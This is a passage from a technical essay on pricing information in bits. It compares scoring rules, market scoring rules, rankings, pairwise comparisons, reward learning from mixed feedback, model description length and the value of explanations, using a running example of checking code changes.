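The loss has an exact formula. If the event happens with frequency q when the forecaster states r, miscalibration costs

q log₂(q/r) + (1 − q) log₂((1 − q)/(1 − r))

bits on average. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and it is zero only when r equals q. For q = 0.9 and r = 0.99 it comes to 0.208, the difference between the first two rows of the table.

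The Brier score has a similar breakdown, which Murphy published in 1973:

average loss = uncertainty − resolution + calibration error

Uncertainty is π(1 − π), where π is the share of all changes that are defective. The other two terms are calculated by grouping cases that received the same forecast. Resolution is the average squared distance between each group's defect rate and π. Calibration error is the average squared distance between each group's defect rate and its forecast. For the process that claims 99%, the loss is 0.25 − 0.16 + 0.0081 = 0.0981.

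A buyer can correct calibration error but not poor resolution. A buyer with a record of past verdicts can read "99% sure" as 90% and recover the full 0.531 bits, but relabelling cannot separate sound changes from defective ones that received the same forecast. A report's value therefore depends partly on whether the buyer has the records to correct it.

Calibration error can cancel out everything a person knows. In *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026), 300 novices judged how likely it was that images of white blood cells showed blasts, immature cells that can be a sign of cancer. Half the images showed blasts. At first the novices were on the right side of 50% for about 70% of the images. In the group that later improved most, initial resolution was 0.058 and calibration error was 0.063, which puts the average loss at roughly 0.255. Someone who answered 50% every time would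 have lost 0.25, so this group's probabilities, taken at face value, were slightly worse than no information, even though the novices could tell the cells apart to some extent.

The participants then practised with an AI classifier that was 94% accurate. Some saw its original probabilities, which were too cautious for its accuracy, some saw a well-calibrated version, and some saw only the category. When tested later without the AI, only those who had seen the cautious probabilities were better calibrated. Their calibration error fell to 0.041 and their resolution rose by 0.010, which brings the average loss down to about 0.22.

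### Verdicts on the same scale

A verdict without a probability has no logarithmic score, because "fail" could mean a 51% or a 99.9% chance of a defect. Treating "fail" as 100% would make the score minus infinity at the first mistake. The probability has to come from the verdicts' error rates, which somebody must measure on cases with known answers.

Let t be the share of defective changes that fail, f the share of sound changes that fail, and π the share of defective changes overall. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a defect after a "fail" is πt / (πt + (1 − π)f). A verdict's mutual information is

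I = H(πt + (1 − π)f) − πH(t) − (1 − π)H(f)

where H(q) is the entropy of a yes/no question whose answer is "yes" with probability q. The verdict process in the running example has t = 0.9, f = 0.1 and π = 0.5. It therefore provides 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits per change, and at 10 dollars per change a bit costs 18.8 dollars.

The probability process settles half the changes completely and gives no information about the others, so it provides an average of 0.5 bits per change, at 20 dollars per bit. For 100 dollars, the buyer can reduce the original 10 bits of uncertainty by 5.31 bits with verdicts or by 5 bits with probabilities.

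The gap is much smaller than accuracy alone would suggest. If the probability process had to guess on every change, it would be right 75% of the time, against 90% for the verdict process. The probability reports make up for most of this difference by showing which answers the buyer can rely on.

The price of 18.8 dollars per bit assumes that the buyer knows the error rates. Without any validation, the buyer can't calculate a price. Suppose a buyer knows only that the process was right on 18 of 20 test cases, and assumes it is equally accurate on sound and defective changes. A standard 95% confidence interval for accuracy then runs from about 68% to 99%, so a bit could cost between 11 and 101 dollars. If the process was right on 180 of 200 cases, the interval narrows to between 85% and 94%, and the price to between 15 and 26 dollars.

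The formula also applies to a deployed system. OpenAI's approving agent denied 90.3% of the synthetic overeager cases and about 0.9% of real requests. If the synthetic cases are realistic and the real requests were all harmless, each verdict would provide 0.73 bits on an even mix of dangerous and harmless requests. If one request in a thousand were dangerous, each verdict would provide only 0.006 bits, about half of the 0.011 bits of uncertainty in each request.

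### What a threshold throws away

Developers often turn a probability into a verdict by choosing a threshold. Suppose the buyer of the probability process fails every change with a probability of 0.5 or more. All the defective changes fail, but so do half the sound ones, because the process didn't settle them. Setting t = 1 and f = 0.5 in the formula gives 0.311 bits per change, down from 0.5, and the price of a bit rises from 20 to 32 dollars. If the buyer instead tosses a coin for each unsettled change, the verdicts are right 75% of the time and provide 0.189 bits per change, at 53 dollars a bit.

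The threshold discards the difference between "certainly defective" and "no idea", and nobody can recover it from the verdicts. A buyer who knows the error rates can convert verdicts to probabilities without losing information, by attaching 90% to each verdict of the verdict process. Every "fail" then gets the same probability, whether the case was obvious or borderline.

### A market that pays by the bit

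Robin Hanson designed a mechanism in which money buys information at a fixed rate. In Hanson (2003), *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, and again in Hanson (2007), *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, a patron posts an initial probability, and anyone may replace the current figure with a new one. When the truth comes out, each participant receives the score of the new figure minus the score of the one it replaced. With the logarithmic rule, someone who moves the probability of the actual outcome from r₀ to r₁ receives

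b log₂(r₁/r₀)

where b is an amount of money that the patron chooses. Participants who made the forecast worse have to pay.

The payments in between cancel out, so the patron pays only for the difference between the first figure and the last. Hanson shows that the expected bill is proportional to the fall in entropy if the patron accepts the final probabilities. The factor is b, which is a price per bit when logarithms are to base 2. *LOPMM* (2026), a paper on automated market makers, derives the same relation for any opening prices. The operator's loss, averaged under the closing prices, is b times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between closing and opening prices. If the closing prices are miscalibrated, the true expected bill is smaller by b times the calibration error because the traders bear that loss, and in this sense the patron pays for verified rather than claimed information.

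Suppose a patron opened such a market on the ten code changes with every probability at one half and b at 19 dollars. Someone who ran the verdict process on an untouched change could move its probability to 0.9 or 0.1 and expect to earn 19 × 0.531 = 10.09 dollars, just more than the 10 dollars the check costs. With the probability process they could expect only 9.50 dollars, so nobody would run it for profit. Only processes that can deliver a bit for less than b are profitable. *Uniform-Loss Automated Market Making for Prediction Markets* (2026) gives the patron's maximum loss as b times the logarithm of the number of outcomes. For 1,024 patterns, that logarithm is 10 bits, so the maximum loss is 190 dollars.

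The market also handles second opinions, which were a problem for simple addition. If two independent witnesses to one coin toss trade in turn, the first can expect to earn 0.189b and the second 0.143b. The second is paid only for what the first left unknown, so the same testimony earns less when it comes later.

Researchers have used such markets to forecast whether published findings will replicate. *Are replication rates the same across academic fields?* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2020) describes one for a programme of DARPA, the American defence research agency. Its rule used base 2 and b = 100, so it paid 100 points per unit of logarithmic score. The points had no fixed dollar value because the traders were to share a pool of 4,320 dollars in proportion to their points. *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market* describes a market in which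 traders started with 100 tokens that corresponded to 50 dollars.

Honest trading depends on the traders' preferences. According to *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026), which has AI agents trade under Hanson's rule, a trader will move the price to its own belief if it is risk-neutral and considers only the current round. Settling the payments also requires an answer that people accept, and Hanson assumes that someone can establish the facts later with little controversy.

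### Each scoring rule has its own unit

Bits and squared error gave different results for the five witnesses. Likewise, which process looks cheaper can depend on whether we use bits or the Brier score, which is a squared error. The table compares the verdict process, the probability process, and a better version of the probability process that settles six changes in ten instead of five. All three cost 10 dollars per change and are perfectly calibrated.

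| Process | Bits per change | Dollars per bit | Brier gain per change | Dollars per Brier point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict, right 90% of the time | 0.531 | 18.8 | 0.160 | 62.5 |
| Probability, settles half | 0.500 | 20.0 | 0.125 | 80.0 |
| Probability, settles six in ten | 0.600 | 16.7 | 0.150 | 66.7 |

The improved probability process is better value than the verdict process when measured in bits, but worse value when measured in Brier points. Neither forecaster has misstated anything, and both scores are strictly proper, but the rules give different weight to the last step to certainty. Moving from one half to 90% certainty leaves 47% of the original uncertainty in bits, but only 36% of the original expected Brier loss.

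Hu and Kash (2025), in *Choice of Scoring Rules for Indirect Elicitation of Properties with Parametric Assumptions*, explain that all proper scoring rules agree on the perfect forecast but may disagree about imperfect ones. They cite a 2013 study by Merkle and Steyvers, in which some proper rules ranked forecasters very similarly and others clearly did not. The risk that the choice of rule changes the ranking therefore varies with the rules and the forecasters, and a buyer can check for it by scoring the same reports under two different rules.

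Gneiting and Raftery describe a result by Schervish that explains the disagreement. A proper scoring rule for yes/no events averages over users who differ in how much harm a false alarm does them relative to a miss. The Brier score weights all these ratios of harm equally, while the logarithmic score gives far more weight to extreme ones. Choosing a rule therefore involves judging which decisions matter.

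Ordinary accuracy belongs to the same family. It is proper but not strictly proper, because it rewards a probability for being on the right side of one half and ignores confidence. Suppose only 1% of changes were defective. After a "fail" from the verdict process, the probability of a defect would be only 8.3%, so the best guess would remain "sound" and accuracy would not improve. The verdict would still provide 0.025 bits, at about 400 dollars per bit.

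A good argument for pricing in bits is that the total stays the same however the patron phrases the question, as it should. A patron who wants the ten changes fully settled can ask ten separate questions or one question about the whole pattern, which has 1,024 possible answers. Under the logarithmic rule, the expected cost is 10b either way. Under the quadratic rule in Hanson's 2003 paper, it is 5b for the ten separate questions and 0.999b for the single question.

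The weakness of the logarithmic score is its unlimited penalty for confident errors. If the probability process were wrong about one in a thousand of the changes it called certain, its average score would be minus infinity, however good the rest of its work. If it had stated 99.9% instead of 100%, it would have provided 0.494 bits per change. The Brier loss, by contrast, can never exceed 1 on a single forecast. *Evidence Markets* (2026) explains that market designers usually avoid this problem by assuming traders' beliefs lie strictly between 0 and 1, since a trader who is certain could owe more than any platform could collect. A buyer can cap all probabilities at, say, 99.9%, but the measured number of bits then depends partly on the cap.

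Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores are directly comparable only for forecasts of the same cases, since weather is harder to predict in some places and seasons than in others. Meteorologists therefore use skill scores, which set a reference forecast at 0 and a perfect one at 1. Skill scores are generally not proper, even when the underlying rule is, so a forecaster may gain by hedging. Murphy showed that for the Brier version this gain shrinks as the number of independent forecasts grows. Scores for two AI monitors tested on different code bases are likewise not directly comparable.

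### What no score can elicit

A buyer sometimes wants only a summary of a forecaster's belief. A property of a belief is elicitable if some scoring rule makes its true value the only best answer. The mean is elicitable with squared error and the median with absolute error. The variance isn't elicitable, as Frongillo and Kash (2018) explain in *Elicitation Complexity of Statistical Properties*. If an elicitable property has the same value under two beliefs, it must have that value under any mixture of them.

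This condition rules out the most obvious way to buy information, which is to ask the overseer how many bits of uncertainty remain. An overseer who is certain that a change is defective should answer 0, and so should one who is certain it is sound. Any scoring rule that makes 0 the best answer in both cases also makes it the best answer for an overseer who thinks the two equally likely, because the expected score for any answer is then the average of its scores in the two certain cases. But the true answer for that overseer is 1 bit, so no rule can reward honest answers to this question alone. The buyer has to ask for the probability and compute the entropy from it.

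Many properties can be reached indirectly in this way. Frongillo and Kash call the number of elicitable quantities needed the elicitation complexity, and for the variance it is two, for example the mean and the mean of the square. (They restrict which quantities count, since otherwise one number could encode everything.)

Even this fails for the far tails of a distribution. In *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, Brehmer and Strokorb (2019) prove that no score elicits features such as the extreme value index, which describes how quickly the probability of ever larger values falls. They also prove that, under mild conditions, the elicitation complexity of these features is infinite. Asking for the full distribution doesn't help, because any proper scoring rule can fail to detect very large differences in the tail. A developer therefore can't rely on average scores to find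 which forecaster better predicts how bad an AI system's worst failures could get.

The ground truth available for scoring also limits what can be elicited. Azrieli, Chambers and colleagues (2023), in *Elicitability*, consider a regulator who wants to know what share of patients a drug helps but can test only a few patients. A developer who asks a vendor for the defect rate of an AI system's code is in the same position. If the developer audits one random change, it can pay the vendor 1 − (μ − x)², where μ is the stated rate and x is 1 for a defective change and 0 for a sound one. The vendor does best by reporting the mean of its beliefs about the rate, even though a single audit reveals almost nothing about the rate itself. With two audits, the developer can also elicit the variance of those beliefs, which measures how sure the vendor is. If the rate can be anything from 0 to 1, no finite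 number of audits is enough to elicit the median or the most likely value.

Azrieli and colleagues show that an audit test that is wrong 5% of the time in either direction can elicit exactly as much as a perfect one if the error rate is known, although the payments may have to vary over a wider range. A test that is wrong half the time elicits nothing. The test with a 5% error rate is still worse than a perfect one for learning the defect rate itself.

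## How much information is in a ranking?

Ten code changes can be ranked in 3,628,800 orders, so specifying one order takes up to log₂ 3,628,800 = 21.8 bits. The buyer in the running example starts with only 10 bits of uncertainty about which changes are defective, so more than half of the 21.8 bits must describe the arbitrary order among the defective changes and among the sound ones. When five changes are defective, 5! × 5! = 14,400 orders are equally correct and equally useful to the buyer.

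### What the ranking leaves open

Any ranking of the ten changes fits eleven patterns of defects: no change is defective, only the top one is, the top two are, and so on up to all ten. A buyer who has the ranking and knows the number of defective changes, k, knows the whole pattern, so the only uncertainty the ranking leaves is about k.

The ranking doesn't reduce the uncertainty about k, the number of defective changes, because every order is equally likely whatever k is. The buyer still gives each k its initial probability, which is the number of ways to pick k changes out of ten, divided by 1,024. This is 24.6% for five defective changes and 0.1% for none. The entropy of this distribution is 2.71 bits, so the ranking removes 10 − 2.71 = 7.29 bits of uncertainty. The other 14.5 bits of the message are arbitrary order. At 100 dollars for the ranking, a bit costs 13.7 dollars, against 18.8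 for the verdict process and 20 for the probability process.

The same calculation works for lists of other lengths, at 10 dollars per change.

| Changes in the list | Bits removed | Bits per change | Dollars per bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 40.0 |
| 10 | 7.29 | 0.73 | 13.7 |
| 100 | 95.6 | 0.96 | 10.5 |

A ranking of two changes is a single comparison. Half the time one change is defective and the other is sound, so the answer settles both. The other half of the time they are alike and the answer is random. If the process could also answer "no difference", the comparison would remove 1.5 bits instead of 0.5. The only remaining uncertainty would be whether two similar changes are both defective or both sound. For long lists the price approaches 10 dollars, because the uncertainty about k grows much more slowly than the list. But assuming that a process can rank a hundred changes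 without misplacing any is a much stronger assumption than assuming it can rank one pair correctly.

### Finding the line with four checks

The ranking does not give the level, meaning how many changes are bad, but a few perfect checks in the right places do. The buyer first checks the fifth change from the top. If it is defective, so are the four above it, and the buyer checks the seventh. If the seventh is sound, checking the sixth gives the count. If the seventh is defective, the buyer checks the ninth, then the tenth if the ninth is defective or the eighth if it is sound. If the fifth change is sound, the buyer checks the fourth. If the fourth is defective, exactly four changes are defective. If it is sound, the buyer checks the second, then the third if the second is defective or the first if it is sound.

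This bisection takes at most four checks and 3.1 on average. Three checks would not always be enough, because three yes/no answers can distinguish only eight cases and there are eleven.

Suppose a perfect check costs 50 dollars. Settling all ten changes then costs 500 dollars without the ranking. With the ranking, the total, including its 100-dollar price, is at most 300 dollars and averages 257. For a buyer who needs every change settled, the ranking is worth buying whenever a perfect check costs more than about 15 dollars. A buyer who can't afford any checks and wants to know how many changes are defective gets nothing from the ranking.

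A ranking and a check of one change provide far more information about the number k together than separately. The ranking alone provides zero bits, and a perfect check of one change without a ranking provides 0.08 bits. Checking the fifth change in the ranking provides 0.96 bits.

The ranking adds less information about which changes are defective if the buyer has already checked some of them, because the checks provide some of the same information.

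| Perfect checks already made | Bits the ranking adds | Dollars per bit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.29 | 13.7 |
| Five | 3.93 | 25.4 |
| Nine | 0.81 | 123 |
| Ten | 0 | No finite price |

The order of purchase matters too. Four checks made after the ranking arrives leave no uncertainty, while five made before it leave 1.07 bits on average, because the buyer can't yet choose checks that help locate the line. The price of 13.7 dollars per bit is therefore correct only for a buyer who starts with no information, and even that buyer can't use it to calculate how much the ranking will save on later checks.

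### From comparisons to scores

Real comparisons contain mistakes, and the mistakes turn out to be useful. The Bradley–Terry model, the most common way of turning comparisons into numbers, gives each item i a score wᵢ and assumes that

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(wᵢ − wⱼ)))

Two items with equal scores each win half the time. An item that is one point ahead wins 73% of the time, and one that is two points ahead wins 88%. An analyst can therefore estimate the gap between two items from how often one beats the other. If a judge never made mistakes, the better item would win every time, however small the gap, and the comparisons would reveal only the order. Very large gaps are also hard to measure, because it takes a huge number of comparisons to tell a 99.99% chance of winning from a 99.999% chance. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) shows that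 the worst-case error in the estimated scores is unbounded unless the analyst assumes a limit on how large the scores can be.

The Plackett–Luce model extends this to choices among several items. The probability of choosing item i is exp(wᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(w) over all the items. For a full ranking, the model picks the top item this way, then the next from those that remain, and so on. Three items with scores of 2, 1 and 0 come out in the correct order with probability 0.67 × 0.73 = 0.49.

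Scores of 7, 6 and 5 would give the same probability. Both models depend only on differences between scores, so the zero is arbitrary, and no number of comparisons can show whether the items are all good or all bad. The same problem arises when developers train AI systems on human preferences. According to *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), there is generally no unique reward function that best fits a set of preferences, but there is one if the reward for a single reference action is known. One known reward is enough there because the model also estimates the differences between rewards. The ranking of ten code changes gives only their order, so it can take four checks.

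Some researchers collect the strength of a preference separately. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses how long people take to answer. In its simulated data, response times improved both the estimates of how far apart two options were and the predictions of which option people would choose. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) instead asks people how much they would pay for the better answer.

### Is it better to compare or to score?

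One argument for always asking for scores is that a buyer can subtract one item's score from another's to get a comparison, and processing a report can't add information about the state. Shah and colleagues tested this argument on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. They gave each of seven tasks to 100 workers, and randomly assigned each worker either to give numbers or to say which of two items had the larger number. They then converted the numbers into comparisons and counted the errors in both groups.

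| Task | Error, comparing | Error, scoring | Median seconds, comparing | Median seconds, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 17% | 98 | 181 |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 | 70 |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 20% | 84 | 144 |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 42% | 316 | 525 |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 29% | 66 | 134 |
| Quality of advertising taglines | 44% | 42% | 251 | 342 |
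| Relevance of search results | 31% | 35% | 105 | 185 |

Comparing was faster in all seven tasks and more accurate in six. The last two rows don't measure verified information, though, because those tasks had no correct answers. The "error" in those rows is how often workers disagreed with one another. The subtraction argument fails because people don't seem to compare two circles by estimating both areas and subtracting. A direct comparison is a separate observation with its own, often smaller, noise.

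If all pairs of circles were equally hard to judge, a direct comparison would provide 0.67 bits about which was larger, and a comparison derived from scores would provide 0.34. For the spelling task, they would provide only about 0.03 and 0.02 bits. But converting scores into comparisons discards information about how much larger one item is, so these figures don't show which method gives better estimates of the actual quantities.

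For that question, Shah and colleagues compare two statistical models. In one, each score is the item's true value plus random noise with standard deviation σₛ. In the other, each comparison shows which of two items is ahead after noise with standard deviation σ is added to the difference. With n measurements spread evenly over d items, the best achievable worst-case squared error per item is

σₛ² d/n for scoring

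between L σ² d/n and U σ² d/n for comparing

where L and U depend on σ and on the range of the true values, but not on n or d. Comparing wins if Uσ² is less than σₛ², and scoring wins if Lσ² is greater than σₛ². In between, the result doesn't decide. A buyer can therefore choose a method from its noise alone, without considering the size of the budget or the number of items, provided both methods cost the same per measurement.

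The theory doesn't settle which method is better across a very wide range of noise levels. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014), an earlier version of the work, gives explicit constants. If the true values lie between −1 and 1 and σ is 1, comparing is guaranteed to be better only when scores are about 100 times as noisy as comparisons, and scoring only when they are less than half a percent as noisy. Real cases will usually fall between these limits. The paper's more practical advice is to try both methods on a few items with known answers and measure the noise.

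The 2015 paper also combined the answers of five workers at a time on three of the tasks. For distances, comparing gave roughly half the squared error of scoring, 0.168 against 0.330, and for piano notes it lowered the error from 0.508 to 0.444. For spelling mistakes, scoring had a slightly lower error, 0.350 against 0.358, but the difference is well within the margin of error. Comparing still ordered the texts better, with a rank correlation of 0.277 against 0.129. So the better method may depend on whether a buyer wants to know how many mistakes each text has or which text has the most.

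Making an AI judge choose between two answers can uncover a real difference in quality that its scores hide, or it can turn noise into a confident-looking choice. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), GPT-5 scored answers from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values, and it gave two answers to the same question identical scores 67% of the time. Direct comparisons on 7,000 matched pairs recovered differences in quality that the coarse scores had hidden. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested two older models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini. Their average scores for two sets of answers differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points on a ten-point scale, which wasn't statistically significant. In direct comparisons they still picked winners, but often picked differently when asked again. A buyer needs repeated runs and cases where the better answer is already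 known to tell whether a choice reflects a real difference.

### Comparisons and demonstrations in one likelihood

Reward learning offers the nearest thing to a working common unit for different kinds of report. Its aim is to estimate a reward function, which gives every possible course of action a number for how good it is, from what people do and say. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat each piece of feedback as a choice from a set of options. In a comparison, the person chooses between two courses of action. In a demonstration, the person chooses one out of everything they could have shown. Switching a robot off is a choice between stopping it and letting it continue. If r(c) is the reward for the course of action that option c stands for, then

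P(c) = exp(β r(c)) / Σ exp(β r(c′))

where the sum runs over all the options. The rationality parameter β describes how reliably the person picks good options. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the person almost always picks the best. With two options this is the Bradley–Terry model, and with more it is the choice rule of Plackett and Luce.

If the pieces of feedback are independent given the reward function, the learner can multiply their probabilities, whatever their types, and update a single set of beliefs. Jeon and colleagues measure each type by its expected information gain, which is the mutual information between the person's choice and the reward function. In effect, this measures different outputs in the same unit, bits. It works because all the outputs are about the same reward function and the learner has a model of how each arises from it.

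In the experiments, a simulated robot had to learn what mattered on small grid maps from simulated people who never made mistakes. Demonstrations ruled out many reward functions in the first few rounds but soon stopped helping. Comparisons were slower but eventually narrowed the possibilities further. A mixture of the two, chosen by expected gain, was both fast and precise.

Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, point out that a comparison can never provide more than one bit, and often provides much less. Its information gain is

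the learner's uncertainty about the answer − the person's own uncertainty about the answer

Suppose a self-driving car is learning how fast its owner likes to merge, somewhere between 20 and 30 miles per hour. Asking whether 24.9 or 25.1 is better provides almost no information, even though it splits the range in half, because the owner can't feel the difference and the answer is close to a coin toss. An older method scored questions only by how unpredictable their answers were, so it rated a choice between two identical options as highly as any other question.

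Bıyık and colleagues also prove that collecting demonstrations first and then choosing the questions provides at least as much information as the reverse order. This is because, as with the ranking and the four checks, a buyer can aim questions better after seeing the other report. Their robot subtracts each question's cost from its information gain and stops asking when the result is negative even for the best question. In practice this is a price per bit, but someone first has to decide how many bits a minute of the owner's time is worth.

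### The better source depends on the person

A comparison can provide more information than a demonstration, even though a demonstration is a choice among far more options. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) show this in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* with an example in which many of the possible demonstrations reveal little about the reward function. A person with a low β often picks one of these, while a comparison can leave them out and offer two revealing options instead. Comparisons provide more information when β is below about 1, and demonstrations provide more when it is above. The paper's simulations on grid maps show the same trend.

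In a simpler invented case, a robot can take sixteen routes. Its owner has one favourite, which is equally likely to be any of four candidates. The favourite has a reward of 1 and every other route has a reward of 0. The owner can either demonstrate any of the sixteen routes or compare two of the four candidates.

| β | Bits from a demonstration | Bits from a comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
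| 1 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 1.34 | 0.44 |

Here the switch comes at a β of about 1.5. The value 1 isn't special either, because β always multiplies the reward. If the favourite route had a reward of 2, the switch would come at half that β, and the owner would behave the same way.

The learner's assumption about which options were available matters as much as β. If the robot wrongly believed that the owner was choosing among only the four candidates, it would expect 0.17 bits from a demonstration at β = 1, three times the correct figure, and would ask for a demonstration when a comparison was better. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) objects that the set of options for a demonstration may be huge or even infinite, and treats feedback as a set of orderings instead.

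Setting β too high has the same effect as believing an overconfident reviewer. Ghosal and colleagues prove that the learner's beliefs become more concentrated as its assumed β rises, whether or not the person is that reliable. A learner that sets β too high therefore counts claimed information as verified. They recommend estimating β separately for each type of feedback, using cases where the experimenter has told the person which reward to aim for. In a study with seven people, this improved learning from demonstrations, which were difficult to give with the controls provided, and did not harm learning from comparisons, which were easy to give. They did not account for the time and effort each type takes, so their results rank the types per question, not per dollar.

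### Mixed feedback since 2025

Later work has kept and extended this framework. *MAVRL* (2026) combines comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and stops in one likelihood, and *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) still models feedback as choices governed by β.

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest test. It simulated six types of feedback in ten environments, mostly walking robots and driving tasks, with 10,000 pieces of feedback of each type. The types were ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions of which kinds of situation are good, and comparisons between such descriptions. Other types matched or beat ordinary comparisons across the environments. Adding errors to the feedback reduced accuracy more for ratings and comparisons than for descriptions. Averaging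 the reward models from all six types did as well as the best single type for one simulated robot, but no better than the average type for another. The same number of reports can take different amounts of effort to collect, and Metz and colleagues acknowledge that descriptions would be hard to get from real people.

They also checked how closely each learned reward function matched the true one, and found that the match was a poor predictor of how well the trained robot performed. Reward functions learned from demonstrations often matched the true rewards poorly, yet a simulated humanoid trained on some of them reached nearly expert level. In another environment, the match was close but the robot performed badly.

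## How much information is in a model, a proof or an explanation?

In the running example, the reusable checker is right about 80% of code changes and the verdict process is right about 90%, but the checker may be the better purchase because it costs 1,000 dollars once and the buyer can then run it on any number of changes. This reuse makes models the hardest output type to price. Much of what a model conveys may also follow from data the buyer already has, so it isn't obvious that the buyer learns anything from it.

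### The price depends on the amount of use

The formula for verdicts, with t = 0.8 and f = 0.2, gives 1 − 0.722 = 0.278 bits per change.

| Changes checked | Total bits | Dollars per bit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.78 | 360 |
| 100 | 27.8 | 36 |
| 191 | 53.1 | 18.8 |
| 10,000 | 2,781 | 0.36 |

The checker has no price per bit until the buyer decides how much it will be used. For the original ten changes, it is by far the most expensive of the four processes. At 191 changes it costs the same per bit as the verdict process, and at 10,000 it costs about a fiftieth as much.

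If 100 uses and 10,000 uses were equally likely, a company that bought many such checkers would pay 0.71 dollars per bit overall, because the heavily used ones would provide nearly all the bits. Averaging the two prices would overstate this, at 18.2 dollars per bit. If each run cost 10 cents, the price could never fall below 36 cents per bit. Separately, if only 1% of later changes were defective, the checker would provide just 0.012 bits per change, and 10,000 uses would bring the price down only to about 8.45 dollars per bit.

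Now suppose the vendor trained the checker on the buyer's own archive of past changes, in which the buyer had already recorded every defect. The checker was then computed from data the buyer already has. Processing data can't add information (the data processing inequality), so by Shannon's measure the checker gives the buyer no new information, even if it flags defects the buyer's engineers would have missed.

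### Scoring a model by the data it compresses

One way to give such a model a score is to ask how much it shortens a description of the data. The minimum description length principle, which Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) review in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, defines the length of data x as

L(x) = min [ L(H) − log₂ P(x | H) ]

where the minimum runs over the candidate models H. L(H) is the number of bits it takes to write down the model, and the other term is the number of bits it takes to write down the data with the model's help.

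Suppose a sender and a receiver both have the code changes, but only the sender knows which are defective. Without a model, the sender needs one bit per change to tell the receiver. With the checker, the sender needs 0.722 bits per change but must first transmit the checker. If the checker is a simple rule that fits in 500 bits, the savings offset its length after about 1,800 changes. If it is a neural network with a million 16-bit weights, that takes about 58 million changes.

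Finzi and colleagues warn that counting stored weights can greatly overstate the information in a network, especially a large one trained on little data. Sequential predictive coding, also called prequential coding, avoids sending the weights. Sender and receiver start with identical untrained networks. For each label in turn, the sender encodes it using the network's current prediction, then both sides train on it. The total message length is Σ log₂ 1/Pᵢ(zᵢ), where Pᵢ(zᵢ) is the probability the network gave to label zᵢ just before training on it.

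Suppose the first hundred labels take 1 bit each, the next hundred 0.9, the next hundred 0.8, and all later ones 0.722. Ten thousand labels then take 7,273 bits, a saving of 2,727. A checker fully trained from the start would have saved 2,781. The difference of about 53 bits is the area between the learning curve and its final level. Finzi and colleagues use this area as a rough estimate of how much information the network has absorbed. They also describe a more rigorous method, in which a second network learns from samples that the first one generates, but it usually takes 2 to 10 times as long. The rough estimate is typically several times larger, though the two methods often rank datasets similarly.

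The saving in this code is a gain in logarithmic score, which also measures the verified information in a probability. The network must predict each label before seeing it, so memorising old labels does not raise its score. But the result depends on the number of labels, just as the value assigned to the checker depends on the number of uses.

### Why an explanation can add nothing

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) prove a result like the data processing inequality for explanations in *Explanations are a Means to an End*. Let X be the features of a case, such as the text of a code change, Ŷ a model's prediction about it, and Z an explanation computed from the features and the prediction. Let R stand for the best expected payoff that anyone could achieve with the information in brackets. Then

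R(X, Ŷ, Z) = R(X, Ŷ)

The proof compares a person who has the features and the prediction with one who also has the explanation. The first person can compute the explanation, so both have the same information, and by a theorem of David Blackwell's neither can do better than the other in any decision. In bits, the explanation adds I(S; Z | X, Ŷ) = 0, where S is the state. If the features include everything the model used, the same argument shows that the prediction adds nothing either.

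The result doesn't cover explanations that draw on anything else. A reading of an AI system's internal activity depends on the system's weights as well as the input. If the question is about the weights, for example what data the system was trained on, the reading can give new information even to an ideal reasoner who has seen the input and output.

Real readers don't extract all the information in the features. Guo and colleagues describe one kind of reader who gets only a blurred version of it. An explanation can help this reader by making a useful pattern easier to find. They also describe a reader who has the right beliefs but doesn't always choose the best action, and an explanation can help here by showing when to trust the prediction. But it can't help a reader who has no idea how features, predictions and outcomes are related, unless it directly states something like the probability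 that the prediction is right.

### Measuring the value of an explanation

Guo and colleagues therefore propose three measures.

| Measure | Definition | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretic value | R(X) − R(∅) | An ideal reasoner with the features, against one who knows only the prior |
| Human-complementary value | R(X) − R(A) | An ideal reasoner with the features, against one who sees only A, the decisions people made without the explanation |
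| Behavioural value | B − B₀ | The average payoff of real people with the explanation, against that of people without it |

The theoretic value is the same for every explanation, because it measures how much there is to gain from using the features well. If it is small, no explanation is likely to help much.

In a medical demonstration by Guo and colleagues, the decision was whether to perform a biopsy. A biopsy scored 1 if the patient was ill and 0 if not, and no biopsy always scored 0.5. Using chest X-rays and blood tests from hospital records, they estimated a theoretic value of about 0.12, roughly a quarter of what an ideal reasoner could get from the prior alone. The human-complementary value was also about 0.12, so the baseline decisions captured very little of the available information. But those decisions came from a rule applied to radiologists' reports, so the figure doesn't measure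 how much real doctors would have missed. Showing similar past cases conveyed more about the illness than highlighting the features behind the prediction, though neither came close to 0.12 by itself.

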